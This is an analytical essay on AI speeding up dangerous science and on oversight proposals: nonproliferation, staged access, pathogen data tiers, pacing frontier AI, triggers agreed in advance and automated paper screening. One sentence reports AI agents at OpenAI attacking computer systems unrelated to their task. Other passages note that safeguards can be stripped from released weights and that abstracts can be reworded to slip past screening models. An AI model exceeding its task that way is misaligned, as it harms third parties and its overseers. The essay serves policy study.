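Computer engineers have a formula, known as Amdahl's law, for how much faster a whole task becomes when only part of it accelerates. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the original time goes *a* times faster and the rest stays the same. The overall speed-up is

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*a*)

The heart drug amlodipine took 23 years to go from discovery to national use in Britain. The first three stages, which brought it as far as phase III trials, took six of those years. If AI made those stages ten times faster, *f* would be 6/23, or 0.26, and *a* would be 10. The whole process would be only 1.31 times faster and take 17.6 years. Someone who could stop after the first three stages would wait about seven months instead of six years.

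| Speed-up of the first three stages | All stages | First three stages only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 years | 6 years |
| Twofold | 20 years | 3 years |
| Tenfold | 17.6 years | 7 months |
| Hundredfold | 17.1 years | 3 weeks |

For the same drug, Narayanan and Kapoor could correctly conclude from the "all stages" column that AI has hardly changed the health service, while MacAskill and Moorhouse could correctly conclude from the last column that it has transformed research.

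The last column matters more for preventing misuse. The control in the earlier example took three years to put in place. It would be ready three years early if the gap to harmful use were six years, but about two years and five months late if the gap were seven months. The later stages would still take 17 years in every row, so a defence that had to pass through them would benefit very little from the faster research.

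This calculation illustrates the structure of the problem and does not forecast any weapon. Two of the three accelerated stages are trials in people, which AI could hardly make ten times faster and which an attacker would not need. The drug's history does not indicate how long a weapon would take to make.

The formula also shows that a tenfold speed-up for any single technology would require AI to accelerate steps that account for at least 90% of the original time, even if it made those steps instantaneous. MacAskill and Moorhouse can reply that they are forecasting total progress across all fields, and that many fields could advance much faster than medicine. This is a fair answer about total progress, but overseers have to deal with one discovery at a time, and each has its own slow steps.

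### How fast research was changing in 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from AI companies measuring their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) examines how its researchers use coding agents, AI systems that can carry out long tasks on a computer. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), these agents succeeded without human help on the following shares of researchers' tasks.

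| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for running finished models. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement of what was worth trying. They sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited those ideas to people. But they said OpenAI's Codex had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

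If research consisted entirely of tasks lasting two to four hours, and agents finished 46% of the work instantly, the partial speed-up formula implies that research would go 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because people have to choose the tasks and check the results. It could also be larger, because agents can run many experiments that people wouldn't have time for. On an average day in October, OpenAI's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher.

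METR's outside estimate for another company, Anthropic, happens to give the same number. After studying Anthropic for 11 weeks, METR found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the tests are analysed, and a figure of 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

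This was not a controlled experiment, and readers cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public figures on how much of this research AI performs. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings used to calculate the figure, so the change over six months is probably more informative than the exact percentage.

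The doubling in the pace of AI research in 2026 is far short of a tenfold increase. It has also happened in a field that suits AI unusually well, because AI research is done mostly on computers and researchers can often tell at once from a test whether a change has worked. The same models are unlikely to speed up biology and chemistry as much.

### Proofs and robots

Mathematics depends even less on the physical world. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released new results from an internal model, many with formal versions that a computer can check. It also published summaries of the model's reasoning, which mathematicians can examine, as The Rundown AI points out.

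OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. That is very quick for mathematics, and formal proofs make checking quicker still. However, a proof rarely has a direct harmful use. The main exception is cryptography, where a new theorem can sometimes lead to an attack on a working system.

Robots could bring some of this speed to the laboratory. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the idea to two machines that he and his colleagues built. Adam proposed hypotheses about what certain yeast genes do, then chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them. Eve used a similar cycle to search for new drugs. A more recent system, Coscientist, combined a language model with laboratory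 equipment to plan and perform chemistry tasks.

King thinks his field is ahead of schedule on its main goal, building machines that can make Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. But he finds that most existing systems automate a single task, and that the unsolved problem is connecting them. People are also still better at the parts of experiments that depend on tacit knowledge. Tomašev and colleagues point out that scaling up would probably require purpose-built robots, which somebody has to design, buy and maintain.

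King himself warns that AI scientists could "connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions". For now, though, a few impressive machines are weak evidence that ordinary laboratories are speeding up.

### A model of hidden nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test for the idea that AI will shorten the gap between discovery and use in every field, because they need large quantities of rare material. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, examine the narrower question of whether AI could help a country hide a weapons programme faster than inspectors learn to find one. They think language models might replace some of the specialists such a programme needs, and 3D printing could produce parts that suppliers would refuse to sell.

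Their model is a race between two scores. A country's ability to hide, *P*, starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The world's ability to detect, *D*, starts at 50 and rises in jumps, because governments have usually improved detection only after a crisis. After *t* years,

*P*(*t*) = 120 / (1 + 5*e*^(−*gt*))

where *g* is the growth rate. The chance of detecting a secret programme depends on *P* − *D*. It is close to certainty when detectors are far ahead, 55% when the scores are equal, and never below 10%.

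Allison and Herzog assume that one secret attempt begins somewhere in the world every 20 years on average, as would happen if ten technically capable countries each had a 0.5% chance of starting one in any year. In some versions of the model, the rate can rise as much as fourfold as hiding gets easier. They compare ordinary improvements in detection with a large early investment that brings three big jumps in detection within six years. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years.

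| Doubling time of hiding technology | Ordinary detection | Large investment | Ordinary detection, attempts rise | Large investment, attempts rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (limited AI) | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months (disruptive AI) | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months (transformative AI) | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

With limited AI and ordinary detection, countries that want to hide overtake the detectors after a little more than six years. The large investment in detection keeps the detectors ahead for the whole decade. With transformative AI, that investment makes almost no difference unless the number of attempts also rises, and even then the expected number of undetected attempts is 0.90, which means about a 59% chance of at least one.

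Allison and Herzog call the model a way to organise thinking, not a prediction, and the table should be read the same way. Its bottom row follows largely from the ceiling they chose. The large investment raises detection to 82, while hiding can rise to 120, so hiding eventually overtakes detection if it grows fast enough. If physical limits stopped hiding at 80 instead, detectors would lead again from year six however fast AI improved. Nobody knows where the ceiling is, but it depends more on uranium, buildings and heat that satellites can detect than on the quality of AI advice.

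An undetected attempt may also fail to produce a bomb, and the model leaves out alliances, rivalries and most of the other reasons countries want one. Its most useful result is that when hiding improves quickly, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling its size. Inspectors may find that hard, because sovereignty disputes, testing and bureaucracy can keep a promising method out of use for years.

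Allison and Herzog attribute to Montgomery the more optimistic argument that governments will struggle to fit new technologies into a nuclear programme, as they often have before. This applies Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow organisations to weapons. It is more persuasive for a bomb than for a software attack because a bomb programme is itself a large organisation. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is different because a country's engineers will already be using it at work.

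### Field by field

Cryptography is the most exposed field after software, at least to attacks that run on ordinary computers. If an attack needs a large quantum computer, the gap depends on how soon someone builds one. AI may help people design that computer faster, but not necessarily build it faster.

**AI research** is accelerating too, and its products can reach users as soon as a company releases them, so the gap between discovery and harmful use depends partly on the company's decision to release them. Kapoor and Narayanan think rivals, including makers of models that anyone can download, are at most a few months behind the leading companies, so one company's caution would delay misuse only briefly.

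In **biology**, AI will probably keep shortening the time it takes to design new proteins and simple viruses, but growing an organism and finding out what it does will still take time. The gap would be more likely to shrink a lot if newer models helped beginners with lab work more than the models in the 2025 trial did, or if automated laboratories became common.

In **chemistry**, the drug-discovery researchers found that software can propose toxic molecules within hours. Design was never the only obstacle to making a weapon, since the formulas of several nerve agents have been public for decades. AI has probably shortened the gap somewhat for entirely new chemical weapons, but the risk from known ones depends mainly on who can obtain the ingredients and handle them.

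AI should shorten the gap for **nuclear weapons** least in a country that has no fissile material. Such a country still has to enrich uranium or run a reactor, and both take large, conspicuous plants. Allison and Herzog note that the final assembly of a weapon can take place in small laboratories that inspectors find hard to spot, so better design tools could matter more for a country that already has the material.

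The difference between the speed of discovery and the speed of use will probably be largest in medicine. Even if AI finds a new drug in a week, patients may wait nearly as long for it as before, unless regulators and hospitals change how they test and adopt treatments. The same is true of the vaccines and antidotes that defenders would need against a new agent.

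## Proposals for overseeing faster science

If AI shortens the time between a discovery and its harmful use, overseers can try to lengthen it again, respond faster, or build defences before anyone makes the discovery. Governments, researchers and AI companies have made proposals of all these kinds, several in the autumn of 2026. Few have had a real trial. All have drawbacks, such as delaying treatments, keeping defenders from information they need, and giving more power to whoever decides on access.

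### Keeping dangerous models from spreading

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that if AI systems with the skills of expert hackers and virologists spread widely, they could help terrorists cause a catastrophe. The three propose a nonproliferation strategy like the one for nuclear weapons. Governments would track advanced chips. Companies would guard their models' weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. They would also add safeguards so that models refuse to help with attacks, while vetted researchers keep access for legitimate work. If the strategy worked, *g* would grow for terrorists but hardly change for anyone else.

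Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, objects that the strategy aims at the wrong kind of target. She calls the most advanced models at any moment a frontier target. Training them takes more computing power every year, so only a few organisations can do it and governments can watch them. A fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox. It may be extremely expensive at first, but its cost falls quickly. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing power to train in 2020. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling at that rate, an ability that first cost $100 million would cost $1 million after four years and $10,000 after eight.

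Toner imagines what would have happened to nuclear controls if the amount of uranium needed for a bomb had kept shrinking in the same way. Inspectors would have started by monitoring a few enrichment plants and ended up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects long-term controls on AI misuse to become similarly invasive and still fail.

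The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation gains time for other defences, and Toner supports delaying the spread of dangerous models for a while. They disagree mainly about how long governments should keep trying to prevent that spread. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China, but Toner told 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, that officials had never agreed on the purpose of these controls and had not applied those on machines very rigorously. Such controls may limit how many countries can train a frontier model, but they cannot stop somebody from running an older one on eight chips.

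### Using the adaptation buffer

Toner proposes using the adaptation buffer, the time before a frontier capability becomes widely available, to prepare for its misuse. Governments could help power and water companies rework their security and plan for recovery from a large cyberattack. They could also prepare for biological weapons by screening orders for materials, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains. She offers these as sketches, since she is not an expert in either field.

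The buffer is now short. Since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. That average measures general ability, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

Forecasts can add to this time. Suppose that a capability becomes widely available *b* months after it appears at the frontier, and that forecasters recognise the danger *w* months before it appears. Defenders are then ready in time if

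*d* + *p* < *b* + *w*

The table assumes a buffer of four months and shows how much warning some past responses would have needed.

| Response | Time it took | Warning needed before the capability appears |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on fission papers, 1940 | about 2 months | None |
| Research policy ordered in May 2025 | 20 months | 16 months |
| DNA screening rules ordered in May 2025 | 29 months | 25 months |
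| NIH Guidelines on recombinant DNA, from the first cloning | 39 months | 35 months |

Forecasts may therefore matter more than the buffer itself. Toner wants more trials that measure how much a model helps people with dangerous work. She thought the time to prepare for novices making known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping them. The trial of beginners in the summer of 2025 found no clear benefit in the laboratory, so the warning seems to have come early enough to be useful.

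Toner admits that her plan could fail. A new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she would not "particularly like our chances".

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Toner for 80,000 Hours, objected that defending against new pandemics may be so difficult that preventing them is the only option, in which case years spent on adaptation would have been a mistake. Toner replied that the models will spread anyway. That is a good reason to invest in defences, but they may still not be good enough. She also pointed out that people have long known of ways to poison a water supply or build a bomb inside an airport, and that she knew of nobody who had done either. Police work and a shortage of capable people who want to cause mass death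 also protect society, but nobody knows how well they would do so if such attacks became much easier.

### Staged access

When a company gives a new model to defenders first, attackers wait longer and defenders start repairs earlier, so *g* grows while part of *p* is already under way. Bernardi and colleagues recommend this for frontier models, partly because developers can watch how a small group uses a model before everyone has it.

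The results of restricting access to a model have depended on whether the company kept control of the weights. Meta gave researchers its Llama model on request, and somebody leaked it online a week later. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview but could not copy it, so they kept their nine-week head start, although volunteer maintainers could not make full use of those weeks.

A less careful developer can undermine staged access by releasing a similar model to everyone. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams with access to the weights can often remove safeguards cheaply. The people choosing the first users may also leave out somebody important. Bernardi and colleagues note that the UK AI Safety Institute had not received frontier models before their release, reportedly in part because companies found it hard to deal with several countries' institutes at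 once. Still, giving the first users a head start of even a few weeks does the public little harm, and a company can do it without waiting for a new law.

### Controls on biological data

Biologists could also restrict some of the data that models learn from. More than a hundred researchers endorsed this idea at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of Asilomar. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels for such data, which I summarise here by what a model could learn from the data at each level.

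| Level | What a model could learn | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in the viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or escape detection | Proof of the user's identity |
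| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural ones | Screening before any access |

At the top two levels, scientists would run their software on a secure computer system and take away only results that somebody had checked. Health researchers in England already work with patient records this way, though not to train large AI models.

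Some evidence suggests that training data affect what biological models can do. The developers of two such models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out data on certain viruses, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When researchers later trained Evo 2 on the missing data for human viruses, it improved, including at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Omitting data therefore offers little protection if anyone can find the data and add them back.

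The proposal covers only new data, and a great deal of viral data is already public. Some models also predict how well a virus will grow from its genetic sequence alone. If these models keep improving, restrictions on laboratory measurements will achieve less, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would then have to revise the levels. They argue that controls on new measurements could delay a dangerous model even as computing gets cheaper, because measuring what each change does to a virus takes money and skill. The plan as a whole is untested. It would need similar rules in other countries and an independent Pathogen Data Board with authority over all scientists, including those without federal funding.

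### Pacing AI development

Slowing AI itself would lengthen the gap before use for every discovery that AI speeds up, including those whose dangers nobody has foreseen. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to accelerate its own development and that a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task.

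Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Training would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to make their models safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He mainly wants the time for research on controlling AI systems, but it would also help legislators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), published that June, he had complained that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to change completely.

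Only the first step, working with embedded evaluators, has begun. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, reports that Anthropic has started this work. It also outlines a law that would include speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own improvement entirely.

The second step soon faced a challenge under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei on the day his essay appeared. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in federal court in California, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that a collective slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to each company slowing down by itself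 or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to the companies asking the government for regulation. A speed limit set by law would therefore avoid their main complaint, but it would have to pass Congress, which Amodei describes as slow.

Other critics think the slowdown would be too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is less worried about the lead, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that computing power will increasingly substitute for researchers as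 AI does more of the research. This reasonably answers the fear that a modest slowdown would hand China the lead, but it does not show that the United States could slow down alone for many years.

The companies' motives are also in question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, grants that the proposal may be sincere but argues that extra time would also suit the leading companies' strategy. These are strong reasons for somebody outside the companies to set the limits, though a self-interested proposal can still be a good one.

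A slowdown that binds only the leading companies could also shrink the adaptation buffer. Suppose these companies would reach a dangerous capability in month 12 and the makers of downloadable models would reach it in month 16, giving defenders four months of early access. If the slowdown delays the leaders until month 18, the makers of downloadable models may not get there until month 22, provided they depend on copying the leaders. If they do not, they will still get there in month 16, and defenders will have had no early access.

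### Triggers agreed in advance

Officials can shorten *d* by agreeing in advance on what would make them act. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, describes an alert from 2023, when H5N1 flu infected a father in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. If the virus had begun to spread between people, the United States would have needed to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days. Panjabi's team saved time because it had already settled on sustained transmission between people as the trigger. It compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from earlier years, found no unusual rise and avoided a false alarm by not alerting the president.

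He proposes three triggers for AI and biology, each with its own action.

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Somebody without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert | Independent testing of models before release |
| Somebody orders a worrying AI-generated sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory | Marking and tracing the output of biological design tools |
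| AI greatly reduces the practical experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop machines |

These triggers are harder to apply than the flu trigger. Panjabi does not say how far the need for experience would have to fall, and the results of the 2025 trial of beginners were so uncertain that officials could have argued that the trigger had been met or that it had not. The actions are also slow. Tracing tools, for example, would already have to exist for anyone to recognise many of the sequences in the second trigger.

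A trigger therefore does little about *p* unless governments have already built the machinery to respond and keep it ready. This is possible. The Food and Drug Administration's procedure for treating a single patient was already old when doctors needed it for KJ Muldoon. Somebody must also have a duty to act. On 6 October 2026 President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord, but Panjabi objects that it largely lets the companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

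### AI-assisted review

Reviewers could use AI to read research proposals and papers, which would shorten both *n* and *d*. Bloomfield and colleagues describe automated risk scoring, in which software rates work before it goes ahead and, if the score is high, stops it or sends it to a person. DNA suppliers already handle sensitive orders in much this way. For papers, the evidence comes mostly from experiments, such as the study that used GPT-4.1 to score biology preprints.

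To illustrate the possible errors, suppose biologists post 26,000 preprints a year, close to the rate in that study, and one in a thousand is dangerous. Suppose also that the software catches 90% of the dangerous ones and that a person needs two working days to check each paper it flags.

| | People read everything | Software flags 5% of harmless papers | Software flags 1% of harmless papers |
|---|---|---|---|
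| Papers for people to read | 26,000 | about 1,320 | about 280 |
| Full-time reviewers | 236 | 12 | 3 |
| Harmless papers held up for checking | all | about 1,300 | about 260 |
| Dangerous papers the software misses | – | about 3 | about 3 |

The software saves an enormous amount of labour, but even in the better case more than nine in ten flagged papers are harmless. False alarms would probably affect people developing vaccines and treatments most, because their papers use many of the same words as dangerous ones. The missed papers would not be random either, because an author who wanted to avoid review could reword an abstract until the software passed it. If every journal used the same model, that abstract would then pass at all of them. The real error rates are unknown, and the two models in the preprint study gave very different results for the same papers.

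Software cannot take responsibility for a mistake, so the rules for automated review have to say who does. Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to have a guaranteed decision time and an appeal to a neutral body. These protections suit automated review well if the software may only refer a paper to a person, and a named official has to justify any decision to block it. Responsibility is harder to assign when the software misses a paper it should have flagged, because nobody made a decision about that paper. The agency that chose the software and set its threshold should probably be responsible, and it could test the system regularly with planted examples.

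### Reporting deadlines

Laws that require companies to report accidents and misuse shorten *n* for everyone else. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's law will give them 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

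These deadlines are counted from when a company discovers the incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly may report late without missing the deadline. Fifteen days is also a long time in software, where a model has turned a patch into a working attack in under an hour. In biology, an attacker may need months of laboratory work, so either deadline could leave time to intervene.

A faster report helps only if the officials who receive it can act on it. Bernardi and colleagues say shared reports can also reveal a pattern in failures that individual companies would think were unrelated. Finding such a pattern depends on companies reporting small failures as well as critical ones, and whether a report takes three days or fifteen matters little. A tight deadline with heavy fines may discourage companies from reporting the small failures.

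### Materials and resilience

Some standing safeguards, such as screening DNA orders, work even if nobody has noticed the particular discovery. Edward You represented the FBI when officials wrote the 2010 voluntary screening guidance. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls that they did much less about the customer's intentions than about the sequence. He would now bring in people who understand logistics and the relationships between buyers and sellers. AI strengthens his argument because it can produce sequences that are on no screening list, while a customer with no laboratory and no plausible purpose is still suspicious whatever the order contains.

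Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean society's capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. Preparations for an attack on the power grid could include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the system. These would work just as well against a storm or a hacker who used no AI. Governments can also act on a forecast, as American research agencies did when they funded work on protecting important software before AI tools for finding flaws became widespread.

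Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue that AI and cheaper DNA technology are putting abilities that once belonged to state biological weapons programmes within reach of many more people. Their report treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test of biological monitoring, and covers manufacturing, supply chains and help for other countries as well as medicine. Its title also refers to a second benefit, deterrence: an attack that would do little damage is less tempting. That may work on a government with a clear aim, but is less likely to work on somebody who wants to kill at random.

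General preparations are expensive, and politicians get little credit for an attack that never happens. They also cannot protect against every threat. A stockpile of masks, for example, does not help against a stolen encryption key. But they are the only measures here that still help when the time between discovery and use is close to zero.

### What the proposals cost

Amodei, who wants AI to advance more slowly, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a slowdown delays a drug's discovery by a year, patients may get it a year later, unless a queue for clinical trials would have held it up anyway. Controls on data can delay research too. Committees at NIH sometimes take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary.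 To avoid such delays, Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their restrictions on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

Secrecy can also keep information from people who need it for defence, and vetted access does not help defenders whom nobody has thought to vet. During the H5N1 dispute, officials could not set up a way to share the details with health agencies in time. The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding raise the same problem, since smaller organisations do not know which of their systems to replace first.

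Whoever controls access also gains power. Toner told 80,000 Hours that people worried about catastrophic AI often prefer only a few developers, who are easier to regulate and can coordinate more easily. She understands the reasoning but points out that very powerful small groups have usually been bad for everyone else. She does not think everybody should have access to everything either, and she does not know how to find the middle ground. Public information about what companies are building would help, as would more technical experts in government.

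She also asks how society would spread the power out again once the danger had passed. NIH faced a milder version of this problem because its first recombinant DNA rules included no procedure for relaxing them. New restrictions on models or data could state from the start what evidence would justify ending them and who would judge that evidence.
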